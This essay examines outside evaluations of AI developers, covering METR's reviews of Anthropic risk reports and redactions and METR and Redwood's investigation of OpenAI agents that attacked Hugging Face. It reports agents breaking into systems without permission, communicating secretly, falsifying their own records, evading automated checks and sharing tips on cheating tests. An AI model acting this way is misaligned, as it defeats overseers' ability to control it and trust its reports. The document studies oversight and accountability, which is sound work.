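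- **Materiality:** whether any redaction is material to METR's disagreements with the report.

Anthropic had attributed four of the redactions to intellectual property and one to public safety. METR found that one of the four was commercially sensitive but contained no intellectual property, and that Anthropic should also have cited operational security for the fifth. METR thought publishing any of the five passages would have some downside for Anthropic and wouldn't greatly improve the public's understanding of the risk. But it thought Anthropic could have released part of one passage with little downside.

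These criticisms are modest, but readers could not have made them themselves. A company that knows a reviewer will check each label also has less reason to describe a commercial matter as a safety matter.

The materiality criterion is oddly narrow because it covers only METR's disagreements. A redacted passage that reassured METR could affect its conclusions as much as one that worried it. METR partly made up for this by stating that the redacted information had little influence on its conclusions overall, and by marking where it had influenced them.

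METR did not assess whether Anthropic should have published what it told METR in private messages, and some of it was important. For example, Anthropic had reported that Opus 4.6 was much better than earlier models at secretly completing suspicious side tasks. It then told METR that the experiments behind this result had methodological problems and that the model was probably worse at this than reported. This made METR slightly less worried about the result but slightly more worried that Anthropic's other experiments had undetected problems.

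Other messages led METR to drop objections. For example, it had wanted more analysis of why Opus 4.6 refused AI safety research less often than earlier models. Anthropic explained this privately, and METR withdrew the point but kept it in the review with the label "issue resolved by private correspondence". Readers can therefore tell that METR was satisfied by an explanation they haven't seen.

The May review had no redactions to judge, but Anthropic's section on automated research relied heavily on unpublished evidence, and METR did not examine whether Anthropic was right to leave it out. A developer could therefore avoid having its redactions checked by keeping sensitive material out of the report entirely. Nothing suggests that Anthropic left the evidence out for this reason, but a reviewer's criteria should cover omitted material as well as redactions.

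### When the reviewer's comments change the report

METR's comments lead to changes in Anthropic's risk reports, which METR does not sign. Those comments count as outside assistance under the definition used for experts and their lawyers, though in this case the evaluator is helping the developer.

Reviewers ought to give this kind of help, since the public is better off with a correct survey count and Anthropic remains responsible for its own text. But METR then judges a report it has helped to improve. This went furthest in May, when METR wrote its updated review before Anthropic had made the changes. METR expected the public report to match them in content, if not in exact wording, and promised a further review if Anthropic made other changes that materially affected METR's opinions. A reviewer who has withdrawn an objection after getting the correction it asked for isn't well placed to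 notice new problems in the corrected version.

In the Ecuadorian case, Stratus secretly wrote an expert's report, the criticism of that report and the expert's replies, so the apparent debate did nothing to test the report. METR and Anthropic, by contrast, are separate organisations that exchange comments under their own names, and METR has published the objections it later withdrew. Because of this disclosure, readers can treat the updated reviews as independent judgements while making some allowance for METR's part in the revisions.

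But METR's appendices help only people who read METR's reviews. Someone who reads only the revised risk report needs a similar note there, such as "METR found that we had counted a missing answer as a negative one, and we have corrected this." Without it, readers may credit Anthropic with catching errors that METR found.

Anthropic's conduct provides a little evidence that disclosing drafts need not stop people from writing them down or sharing them when they work on risk reports. That is the usual objection to disclosure, and American lawyers and experts did stop before 2010. Anthropic could have vetoed the March reviews, including the February version that METR told everyone to read, but it let METR publish them. Two months later it allowed the same arrangement again, although the original May review was more embarrassing. One company's conduct over one spring doesn't prove that others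 would accept this, and Anthropic may have been keen to show that its reviewer was free to criticise.

### A verdict with most of the best evidence removed

METR had much deeper access for its next project, which studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. If AI greatly speeds up the development of better AI, dangerous abilities could appear suddenly. METR's researchers worked on the project for about 11 weeks, from 12 August to 29 October 2026.

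METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (5 November 2026) reported that most of the staff on the project thought Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate applies to well-specified tasks, and METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reported that METR attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to the use of AI, also with a lot of uncertainty.

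The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's summary of what it saw. The material included test scores for unreleased models, figures on computing power and code, internal surveys, and about 15 interviews that excluded particularly sensitive topics. Anthropic held back relevant information in a small number of cases. Two Anthropic researchers met METR's team frequently, collected data, did analysis and gave feedback.

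This was substantial help from employees of the company METR was evaluating, and METR was right to disclose it. Without it, METR could hardly have made sense of so much unfamiliar data. But METR believed these two employees knew more about measuring this acceleration than anyone else at Anthropic, so few people could have corrected them if they had misread something.

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions freely but redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative", including METR's detailed description of the data. METR published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. It assured readers, as in its redaction summary statement for the Frontier Risk Report, that it had mentioned every redaction important to its conclusions. That assurance is less useful when most of the best evidence is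 redacted.

METR acknowledged that the redactions meant the public would have to trust its judgement far more than was ideal. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to fit it together. The public could not weigh that evidence or reconcile it with other sources. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* notes that METR's team had some disagreements.

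METR saw no sign that a shortage of ideas, computing power or data would significantly slow progress over the next 12 months. But its understanding of these obstacles had changed several times as it received more detailed information, and it was not confident in its forecast. Another specialist with the same data might have spotted an obstacle that METR missed, but according to thezvi, Anthropic had redacted the analysis of obstacles, so readers could not check it.

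Readers could see that, on Anthropic's index of test scores, its models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic had published a figure of 1.7 in a document about its Haiku 5.5 model. According to Infobae, METR's figure was higher because it included models that Anthropic had not released. The index measures tasks with easily checked answers, so it may exaggerate progress on other work.

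### Anthropic's defence and the response

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic and the executive responsible for its safety policy, replied the same day. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) carries his statement. He wrote that METR had been completely free to reach its own conclusions, many of which he shared. He acknowledged that Anthropic had "redacted a lot" and that this made METR's work harder to check. But he said the details of what was driving the acceleration were commercially sensitive, and publishing them risked "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", which would worsen the risks that concerned METR. He thought Anthropic had made the right trade-off, though it was still assessing the pros and cons.

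The argument about a roadmap is a good one, because it would be strange to warn the world about the speed of AI development by publishing instructions for speeding it up. But a company could use the same argument to withhold almost any evidence about its progress, and Anthropic also had ordinary commercial reasons to want this material kept secret. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reported that Anthropic was planning to sell shares to the public later that month.

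In March, readers could see the reason for each redaction and whether METR agreed with it. The November redaction summary gives one general reason, in Anthropic's words. The November report was much longer, so a full list would have taken more work, and METR explained that some redactions were hard to describe without revealing secrets. Still, labelling each one as commercial, safety-related or both would have let readers judge how much of the redaction McCandlish's stronger argument covered.

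A ban on suppressing unfavourable findings would not have helped here, because Anthropic left the conclusions intact. It is also unclear whether the main conclusion was unfavourable. It was awkward for a company whose chief executive had called for slower progress in September, but some investors may have been pleased to read that Anthropic was developing its models twice as fast.

Outside readers disagreed about whether the report was worth having in this form. thezvi praised Anthropic for allowing the investigation and would have liked fewer redactions, but wrote that "if this is what it takes to get the report then so be it". He thought METR was implying that the unpublished evidence made a stronger case than the published figures. He also supported the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and thought lawmakers should want to see the full report. If a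 second group of experts read it confidentially, they could test METR's judgement without giving the details to competitors, which would answer part of McCandlish's objection.

Brinsa (2026) was more critical in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, complaining that the public had received "the verdict without the evidence". He was most interested in another document that METR had read in two versions.

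### The public and private versions of the August report

On the same day as its assessment, METR published a review of the section on automated research in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. The spring reviews had compared an earlier text with a later one. This time METR had both the published version and a private one.

In the public version, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa describes the private version as less certain. Its central estimate was just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely to be too high than too low. But Anthropic added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".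 KSL quotes METR's view that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

Anthropic's public sentence was a defensible summary of its central estimate, but leaving out the doubt made a close call look fairly clear. Readers can at least see where a paragraph has been blacked out, but they would have had no reason to suspect from "not yet by a factor of 2" that a less confident version existed.

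The difference also affected how close Anthropic seemed to its early warning threshold for automated research. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

METR could make the comparison because Anthropic had invited it in. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose Anthropic's directors, also had the power to request an outside review of the August report. It had not done so when thezvi discussed the report in *Anthropic Risk Report*, where he recommended that it request one next time.

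## The outside investigation of OpenAI's Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An outside report on an accident like this can hurt a developer more than an ordinary evaluation can, because it may show the developer was careless. OpenAI still asked METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, to examine how its agents had behaved.

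In an update on 29 July, OpenAI (2026) promised that the two groups would publish the terms and scope of their work along with their findings. This was a concession, since such terms were confidential in the contract excerpts OpenAI had released the year before. METR's 91-page *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) came out on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's own 37-page account.

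### What METR disclosed about the terms

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR investigated the incident with Ryan Greenblatt, the chief scientist of Redwood Research. Their report covers the main terms.

| Term | The arrangement | How METR disclosed it |
|---|---|---|
| People and time | Three researchers, six days at OpenAI over three visits | On the second page; an appendix dates each visit |
| Period covered | 26 June to 13 July, set by OpenAI | In a footnote on the second page; OpenAI's reasons come later |
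| Questions | Seven, one of them added at OpenAI's request | In full, with a list of excluded topics |
| Money | No payment, but free use of OpenAI's models | On the second page; a footnote values the free use at about $400,000 |
| Redaction | OpenAI could remove any non-public information except the broad scope and terms | In a summary statement on the first page, with notes in the text |
| Other comments on drafts | OpenAI could suggest further changes | By kind of change; an appendix dates each round |

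None of the expert reports in the court cases came with an account this full. METR also wrote "OpenAI stated" or "OpenAI attested" before many claims it relayed from OpenAI. For example, OpenAI attested that the agents' records were unredacted, and METR added only that it had noticed no sign of redaction.

The free use of models went straight into the work, so METR made no profit from it. But the investigators depended heavily on OpenAI. An outsider with the same records and no help from OpenAI would have needed $400,000 just to analyse them in the same way. OpenAI also raised the investigators' rate limit for its models tenfold between the first visit and the last.

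People who read only a summary learned less about the terms of the investigation. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) condensed the report into a five-minute post. It included the limits on scope and the lack of payment, but not OpenAI's right to redact, its comments on the drafts or the free use of its models.

### A scope that left out OpenAI's own conduct

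OpenAI told METR that it started the period on 26 June because a model first gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's internal systems that day. It ended the period on 13 July because the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face was that day. Those dates make sense if the only subject is the attack on Hugging Face, but the agents had been communicating without permission since May and kept breaking into OpenAI's systems until 19 July.

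METR's records supported the end date, but the agreement did not let METR check the reason for the start date. Nearly all the material it reviewed dated from 7 July or later. It saw one earlier record of an agent's work and relied on OpenAI's assurance that METR had missed no critical steps in the days that followed.

The seven questions were which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they concealed their actions, whether they worked together, and whether the test had contributed. The first six resemble questions METR had proposed for such investigations the day before it reached the agreement, and OpenAI asked for the seventh.

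The seventh question was useful. METR answered that the test had contributed, partly because an estimated 30 to 40% of its target programs were impossible to break into in the intended way. But outside researchers had designed the test, so this answer shifts some of the blame away from OpenAI. The agreement excluded most of the questions that could have embarrassed OpenAI. The investigators could not assess whether its safeguards had worked, how its training had produced the behaviour, or whether its own investigation and planned fixes were any good. The Decoder reported that METR's proposal for a thorough investigation had included finding out which safeguards were active.

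The investigators also could not examine whether the attack was part of a broader pattern. In September, *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reported that OpenAI's agents had spent about two months on a little-used programming site exchanging tips on cheating in tests. OpenAI confirmed this only after Reuters reported it. Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone and argued that the industry had no standard for disclosing such incidents.

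METR's report contains a hint of the pattern in a footnote, where METR wrote that several researchers had described the models' general tendency, since at least May, to set up unauthorised message boards. The investigators may not have known about the German site. If similar cases had been within their scope, they could have asked OpenAI about them and told readers if it refused to answer.

A wider scope would have needed more people or more time. The three investigators had trouble getting through their seven questions, and they admitted that on some points they hadn't had time to read much of the analysis they had commissioned. OpenAI's own investigation was also still under way, and its staff were busy. These are good reasons to begin with a narrow investigation, but they don't explain why nobody outside the company later got to ask the other questions.

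### How the return visits improved the evidence

OpenAI had planned a single two-day visit, from 29 to 31 July. The investigators warned in the draft they submitted on 1 August that they could not draw confident conclusions, because they did not know how complete the records were or how OpenAI had selected them. OpenAI then invited the investigators back.

Before returning, the investigators proposed a broader set of data that would let them check whether they had seen everything relevant. They were also willing to proceed with the data they had, provided they could describe the gaps. OpenAI chose the second option because collecting the rest would take much more time.

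After the second visit, the investigators estimated that their roughly 285 records covered only a minority of the agents' activity in the attack, and they said so in their next draft. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger sample, estimated the share at roughly 30%, and invited the investigators back again. This time it supplied about 1,200 records, chosen by a simple search that the investigators could understand. They estimated that their final collection covered a little over 90% of the activity on the agents' main message board.

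The investigators did not learn until their third visit that some agents had falsified parts of their own records. A report based on the original two days would have left this out.

OpenAI may have supplied more data for entirely scientific reasons, but with each draft it could also either supply the data or let METR publish an awkward caveat. Disclosing the limits of the evidence therefore seems to have improved the report before publication. It did not produce new questions, and OpenAI kept the end date of 13 July.

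### Four rounds of comments

OpenAI returned comments, redactions or edits on 2, 12, 20 and 24 August. METR wrote that it made "significant edits" the same day it received the first round, and that overall it made corrections and changed the report's "structure, emphasis, clarity, and tone" after OpenAI's feedback.

In its 2025 report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR said that OpenAI's review did not change the tone. This time the tone did change, and readers can't tell in which direction. OpenAI may have asked the investigators to soften an unfair sentence or to explain a technical point more clearly. METR had published both versions of its reviews of Anthropic's risk reports that spring, but it published only the final version of this report.

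METR explained some of its restraint by saying that its investigators were "consciously aware" that their report might discourage developers from bringing in outsiders after future incidents. This affected their decisions during drafting, editing and redaction, but METR stood by its substantive claims. The concern is reasonable, since a company can keep an accident quiet more easily than a new model. But a reader trying to judge how badly OpenAI's agents behaved has the same text to work from, whether METR held back for the public's benefit or for OpenAI's.

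METR handled the redactions more precisely. Its private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 extracts from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI limited the public version to 30, citing intellectual property. METR paraphrased others in curly brackets, so readers can see which words are the agents' own. It also marked places where OpenAI had removed figures or details of how OpenAI trained and used the main model. The summary statement on the first page depends on what METR considered important, which is also a weakness of the one in METR's Frontier Risk Report.

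### An OpenAI model as the analyst

The investigators received about 1,300 records, many of them millions of tokens long. The three investigators could not read all of them in six days, so they delegated most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. It searched the records, classified what it found and selected passages for them to read. Copies of the same model had made up about 5% of the agents in the attack. The rest were copies of an internal OpenAI model that the investigators could not use.

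METR disclosed several problems with the model's work. While preparing a chart for an early draft, the model overlooked a large amount of data, and the investigators did not notice for some time. It invented differences between two sets of records. It often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing, and in one case it failed to make clear that an agent had behaved deceptively. When the investigators had an AI analyst review that case again, it replied that the first analysis might have made the behaviour sound too concerning.

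The investigators checked samples by hand and noticed no specific lies, but the model had written well over a thousand pages of analysis, much of it hard to follow. METR wrote that it could not rule out that the model had lied or been deliberately misleading, perhaps because reading about agents that cooperated in secret made it more inclined to do the same.

The risk matters most for the report's most reassuring finding, that the agents often tried to evade automated checks but rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. GPT-5.6 Sol did the search behind this finding, and METR reminded readers there that it would have had trouble telling if the model was misleading it. METR added that the result matched the impression of OpenAI's researchers, but this is weak confirmation because both the model and the researchers came from the company under investigation.

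It is sensible to treat the model's work as outside help from OpenAI, though a weaker kind than an employee's edits. OpenAI had trained the model, paid for its work, and switched off safeguards that were getting in the investigators' way. The model also chose what to examine and wrote up what it found, unlike a microscope, whose manufacturer a laboratory would not normally credit as a contributor. The classification is still debatable, because nothing suggests that OpenAI's staff steered the model's answers.

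METR's disclosure served most of the purposes of disclosing such help. METR named the model, described its main tasks in an appendix and warned about the risk to the findings. That is close to what the Supreme Court of New South Wales asks of experts who use generative AI. Also using a model from another developer would have helped more. Readers asked online whether OpenAI would have allowed this, and the report doesn't explain. OpenAI might have objected to sending confidential records to a competitor, but the investigators could perhaps have run a freely downloadable model on OpenAI's own computers and compared the two models' answers on a sample.

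### Whether the investigation was independent

In its July update, OpenAI called the work a "third-party assessment" that would inform its own report. It used the same phrase in the introduction to its August technical report, but told readers to expect "an independent report" from METR and Redwood. In a blog post that day, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI described "an independent investigation of model alignment issues". The post linked to the outside report, but that passage did not mention that OpenAI had limited the investigation's dates and questions or could redact the report.

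METR also used the word "independent" in its title, though it put "brief" first. METR explained the terms of its work at length, but someone who read only OpenAI's description might wrongly assume that outsiders had confirmed the company's whole account. OpenAI's technical report covers events from May to July, including the break-ins to the company's own systems. METR did not see that report before publication, and checking it was outside the agreed scope. OpenAI wrote that the security company CrowdStrike had helped validate key findings, but its introduction does not describe the terms of CrowdStrike's work.

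Peter Wildeford, an AI policy researcher, argued that OpenAI's terms made a genuinely independent investigation impossible. Nolan reports that he compared it to a plane crash inquiry in which someone had already destroyed the wreckage and the investigators had a few days to read thousands of pages of logs. The comparison is a little unfair, because OpenAI had encrypted and locked away the main model and supplied more records when the investigators found gaps. But the investigators could not rerun that model under different conditions, which would have been one of the best ways to learn why it acted as it did.

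David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, was more worried about the investigators' position. He said their access was "entirely at OpenAI's discretion" and that they would want to stay on good terms with the company. He wanted dozens of people with no such relationship to have as much time and access as they needed. Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, also told OpenAI that the limited scope concerned him. Some forum commenters went further and said that nobody should call a report independent if the company it covers can remove whatever it likes. Most of these people were glad the report existed and blamed OpenAI for the terms.

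The report's defenders can point to what it revealed. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, compared the two accounts. The investigators counted about 1,200 agents on the message board, about 700 of which joined the attack. They also found that the agents could already produce the answers to their test, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to fool an automated scorer. This corrected a common explanation, which OpenAI had given in July, that the agents were after the answers. Forlini noted that OpenAI's technical report was less technical than one Hugging Face had published in July, and contained no examples of the messages OpenAI's agents had sent each other.

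METR and Redwood thought the exercise set "an excellent precedent". They were not neutral about their own project, but its critics also used its findings, and much of their criticism relied on details METR had disclosed.

The investigators' conclusions were more independent than the investigation itself. Nothing in the report suggests that OpenAI dictated what they concluded about the agents. But OpenAI set the dates, controlled the records and could remove evidence from the published text, so "an outside investigation on OpenAI's terms" would have been more accurate than "independent". METR's disclosures let readers see this, but didn't give readers or METR the power to ask the questions that the investigation left out.

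### A federal investigator with subpoena powers

In a Guardian article that September, quoted at length in Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'*, Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI called for a federal body that could investigate serious AI incidents and compel companies to hand over documents and testify. They wrote that, as far as they knew, the only people to examine the attack had done so "at OpenAI's discretion and with its consent". That overlooks Hugging Face, which had investigated the break-in to its own systems but could not see what had happened inside OpenAI.

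Arnold and Llerena model their proposed body on the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes and other transport accidents in the United States. The board can issue subpoenas, interview employees and hire outside experts, and aircraft operators must preserve wreckage and records for it. Arnold and Llerena would let the new body work with groups such as METR. To protect developers, they would allow investigations only after clearly defined triggers, give some confidential information legal protection, and let one agency take the lead so that companies did not face several inquiries at once.

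An investigator with these powers would not need to please the company to be invited back, which would answer Krueger's objection. It could also ask about safeguards and training whether or not the company agreed. It would still need people who could interpret more than a thousand enormous records, and few people outside the AI companies and groups like METR have that experience. Some of the evidence would probably remain secret, but a public body would decide what to withhold.

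OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, seemed open to some federal role. *AI #179 Part 2*, by thezvi, quotes a reporter's notes in which Altman said that federal independent auditing "makes a lot of sense". His remark doesn't amount to support for the proposal, because auditors who visit by appointment would have much less power than investigators who can demand records after an accident.

Arnold and Llerena would also limit each investigation to the incident that triggered it. This would protect companies from open-ended searches, but it could recreate part of the problem with METR's scope. If Congress had defined "incident" narrowly, someone investigating the Hugging Face attack might have had no authority to ask about the German wiki.

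## What standards and laws require AI evaluators to disclose

METR could disclose so much about the terms of the Hugging Face investigation because OpenAI had agreed to let it. Since late 2025, evaluators, researchers, governments and AI companies have worked on rules that would make outside evaluations depend less on a company's goodwill. They have focused mainly on who may evaluate a model, what access evaluators get and who pays them, and less on what a developer may do to a draft and whether readers should be told.

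### Editorial control

The AI Evaluator Forum published AEF-1, a standard subtitled "Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations", in December 2025. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) lists its subjects as independence, access and transparency. METR staff contributed to the standard, so people who negotiate with developers helped write the terms they want developers to accept. Kalkar and colleagues cite it when they complain that developers withhold details of their models and demand results on very short deadlines. Short deadlines can affect a report's wording as well as its tests, because they leave evaluators little time to dispute edits.

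In 2026 the forum endorsed embedded assessments, in which outside evaluators get access like that of a developer's employees, and set minimum conditions for them. As Charnock and colleagues summarise these, evaluators should:

- keep full editorial control of their reports;
- disclose and manage conflicts of interest;
- avoid significant commercial ties to the developers they assess;
- refuse any payment or reward that depends on the result.

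The first condition is the most demanding. METR's reports on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and GPT-5.6 Sol were not embedded assessments, but they would not have met it, because OpenAI had to approve them. The Hugging Face report is harder to judge. OpenAI had no general right to rewrite its conclusions but could redact the evidence for them, which limits an author's control over how convincing they are.

METR disclosed all of these arrangements. Disclosure lets readers see how independent a report is, but it doesn't make the report independent. An evaluator with complete editorial control could still accept 30 of a developer's suggestions, each for a good reason, and disclose none of them.

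### When the developer gets to comment

Researchers who have proposed rules for AI audits mostly agree that a developer should be able to correct mistakes, but they disagree on when it should do so and what readers should be told about the corrections.

Brundage and colleagues would let companies correct facts, and they also want audit reports to follow a standard structure. Their executive summary says the reports should include the audit's scope, level of assurance, conclusions, reasoning and recommendations. It does not list the corrections the company asked for, although one of their complaints about public information on AI safety is that outsiders can't tell "whether negative findings were softened or withheld".

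An audit's level of assurance would tell readers how much the auditor had to take on trust. The first of the four levels matches the best current practice, and auditors at the lower levels rely more on what the company tells them. At the fourth, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, but nobody can yet carry out audits at the top two levels. This label would have been useful on METR's early reports, which depended on OpenAI's unverified answers. It would not show how much a developer had edited a report, because a company could comment heavily on one first-level report and not at all on another.

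Charnock and colleagues would give the developer a limited time before publication to point out factual errors and ask for redactions. The two sides could publish any unresolved disagreement. A detailed report could also summarise the main terms of the engagement and explain how they limited the evaluators' access, independence or "ability to report findings".

That is close to an assistance statement, but it describes what the developer was allowed to do rather than what the developer did. METR's notes on its OpenAI reports have the same limitation.

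Charnock and colleagues also discuss an exit clause that would let a developer block the findings, though the public would still learn the purpose and dates of the assessment. The clause might persuade nervous companies to take part. It would also be better than the silent exit in METR's Frontier Risk Report, because readers would know an assessment had taken place and could wonder why they never saw the results. But Charnock and colleagues recommend guaranteeing that developers cannot block publication. They also want detailed public reports at least every quarter, and a reply from the developer explaining which recommendations it will adopt.

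Kalkar and colleagues propose a different order, in which the evaluator finishes its findings before the company responds. The company would then fix problems or dispute the findings with reasons, and would have to document what it did and why. If the two sides still disagreed on a technical point, a panel of evaluators who had not worked on the case would review it, and unresolved issues would stay in the record.

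Letting a company object only to a finished text would serve much of the purpose of an assistance statement, because the company's objections would appear under its own name and nobody would have to reconstruct them from drafts. The drawback is that a simple factual error would stay in the final findings until the company responded. Ordinary readers might also miss the exchange. Only the company and the body that licenses evaluators would automatically get the full record, while the public would get a statement of what the evaluator assessed, the overall result and its limitations.

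Kalkar and colleagues propose a better way to handle influence over an evaluation's scope. Before testing starts, the evaluator would record its questions, its methods and the evidence it needs. It would then document and justify any changes to this plan, and its report would separate the planned tests from later exploration. If a company withheld evidence, the evaluator could report that it had too little to reach a conclusion, so the company could not pass by refusing to cooperate.

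With such a plan, readers of the Hugging Face report could have compared exactly what METR wanted to ask with what OpenAI accepted.

### Legal risk and the unredacted version

A developer can also influence a report without commenting on it, if the evaluator fears a lawsuit. Charnock and colleagues argue that evaluators who worry about legal trouble may narrow their testing or soften their conclusions. Comparing drafts would not reveal this influence, because it begins before the first draft. Charnock and colleagues suggest a "safe harbour", a promise in the contract that the developer will not sue over honest work within the agreed scope. It could cover how evaluators report their findings as well as how they test.

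Several proposals depend on someone other than the public reading the whole report. Brundage and colleagues would send unredacted reports to a company's board and executives, and in some cases to regulators. Kalkar and colleagues would give full access to a regulator or court when the company has to correct something. Charnock and colleagues would let evaluators send a government body a largely unredacted report if the company had failed to deal with a very serious problem.

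A second reader like this could check whether the redactions had misled the public, which METR's readers could not do with its November report on Anthropic. But a regulator who compared the full report with the public one would find only the redactions. Any sentences that the evaluator had reworded at the developer's request would be the same in both, because the full report is also a final version.

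### Official guidance on running tests

Governments have given evaluators more advice on testing than on reporting. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published the main international document, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, in July 2026 to support third-party evaluators. The network's ten members include the United States, the United Kingdom, the European Union and Japan.

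The guidance covers automated evaluations, in which software, often another AI model, grades a model's answers. Its main parts deal with choosing, designing, running and debugging an evaluation, but it has no part on writing or publishing a report. The network excluded tests of AI agents and of how models are inclined to behave, which make up much of METR's work. It also excluded the interpretation of results, where a developer's comments usually matter most. For example, OpenAI has no reason to dispute that a model scored 62%, but it may have strong views on whether that score is dangerous.

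The network advises evaluators to decide what they are testing for before they start and to report it, which could still help readers trace outside influence. It also advises evaluators working for a private firm to consider the firm's aims. A company that screens job applicants, for instance, may care more about missing good candidates than about letting weak ones through, or the reverse. Considering these aims is sensible, but it gives the client a say in what counts as success. A report that gives a test's purpose without mentioning who chose it would not show the client's influence.

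The other piece of advice is that evaluators who adjust their prompts or grading rules after seeing early results should record each change, the reason for it and its effect on the results, so that others can judge whether the test was fair. Evaluators could keep the same kind of log for the text of a report, showing which sentences changed after the developer's comments and why.

Members of the network have discussed but not settled what a report should contain. The UK AI Security Institute recorded that people at one discussion thought report templates for third-party evaluators could be useful, but were unsure how flexible to make them and left open how much evaluators should share. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada advises evaluators to disclose their relationship with the developer, document their methods, specify which version of a system they tested, and report uncertainty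 and possible errors.

The companies have their own guidance from an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. Its report on member firms' practices (Frontier Model Forum, 2025) gives three reasons to bring in outsiders: to confirm a company's safety claims, to add independent methods, and to supply expertise the company lacks. The report presents outsiders' work as support for risk assessments by the company's internal teams. An outsider in that position contributes to the developer's report, and the developer decides what to do with the contribution. Google DeepMind handled the tests of Gemini 2.5 Pro this way. This is a reasonable way to get expert help, but it doesn't produce an independent report.

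### Laws on audits and auditors

American states began to pass laws on outside AI audits in 2026, some aimed at developers and others at auditors.

Illinois's SB 315, which became law in July, puts the main duty on large companies that build the most advanced models. Each must publish a framework describing, among other things, how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks. It must also hire a third party every year to audit its compliance. According to Kalkar and colleagues, the audits begin in 2028, and the auditors must be competent and financially independent of the AI companies.

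Financial independence is worth requiring, but it does not by itself make an evaluator independent of a developer. METR takes no money from AI companies, yet it needed OpenAI's approval for its report on GPT-5.6 Sol. An Illinois auditor could likewise have no financial interest in a developer and still depend on it for access, information and permission to publish.

California's new laws put duties on the evaluators. Under SB 813, enacted in September 2026, an organisation can earn official status as an independent verifier if it shows the state "expertise, independence, and documented methods". Developers don't have to use one. A companion law, AB 1405, requires AI auditors to register with the state by 2029. A state official deciding whether a verifier is independent could reasonably ask to see its contracts with developers and check whether they give developers a right of approval.

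Connecticut's law, passed in May 2026, could bring these reports into court. The state will choose up to five verifiers for a pilot scheme, and companies whose systems pass can obtain what the law calls "evidentiary support" in civil cases. If a company sued over harm caused by its AI system relied on a verifier's favourable findings, the plaintiff would want to know whether the company had helped to write them, for the same reasons that Chevron wanted to know who had written Cabrera's report.

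The FRONTIER AI Act, introduced in Congress in July 2026, would require very large developers to undergo an assessment by federally licensed verifiers every six months. A congressional discussion draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would have licensed verifiers audit the most advanced models twice a year and would protect those verifiers from lawsuits except over wilful misconduct. This protection might make a verifier less afraid to publish a harsh finding, but it would probably also protect one who carelessly let a developer rewrite a finding.

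Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill. As Kalkar and colleagues describe it, the government could act only if an evaluation found that a model posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", such as a cyberattack that could kill 50 or more people or cause $1 billion in damage. The words "almost always" helped one side in New Aim v Leung, but here an evaluator's choice between "imminent" and "serious" could decide whether the government had any power to intervene. Developers would therefore have a much stronger reason to comment on drafts, and readers a stronger reason to want those comments disclosed.

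Companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI take on a similar duty to use outside evaluators. Charnock and colleagues quote an appendix that requires signatories to "ensure that adequately qualified independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations". The developer has to find the evaluators and give them appropriate access. The code also requires evaluation results to be reproducible and to hold both within the test and outside it.

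Reproducible results would help expose a developer that had interfered with a measurement, because someone else could repeat the test and get a different answer, but they would do less to expose one that had persuaded the evaluator to describe a correct measurement more gently.

### The White House accord

At the end of September 2026, President Trump met the leaders of the large AI companies and published a document they had signed. Executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and NVIDIA pledged, among other voluntary steps, to have "an independent external auditor or evaluator" assess their safety practices. NPR reported that the document signalled no federal regulation for now.

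The pledge covers more companies than have given METR deep access, but it lets each company decide what "independent" means. According to RBC-Ukraine's *Контроль замість безпеки*, which summarizes Reuters reporting, the pledge contains no clear instructions for carrying out the reviews. By then, more than 200 researchers had signed an open letter asking for fully independent reviews, broad access to models and protection for evaluators against retaliation by the companies.

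OpenAI had called the Hugging Face report independent too, so a company could presumably keep the White House pledge on similar terms.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI have promised

As of December 2026, the most specific rules on publication are in the companies' own agreements with evaluators. Anthropic's began on 12 September, when Dario Amodei publicly committed to embedded evaluators as the first step of a plan to slow progress in AI. Charnock and colleagues quote him as "unilaterally committing" Anthropic to hosting the evaluators and giving them continuing access.

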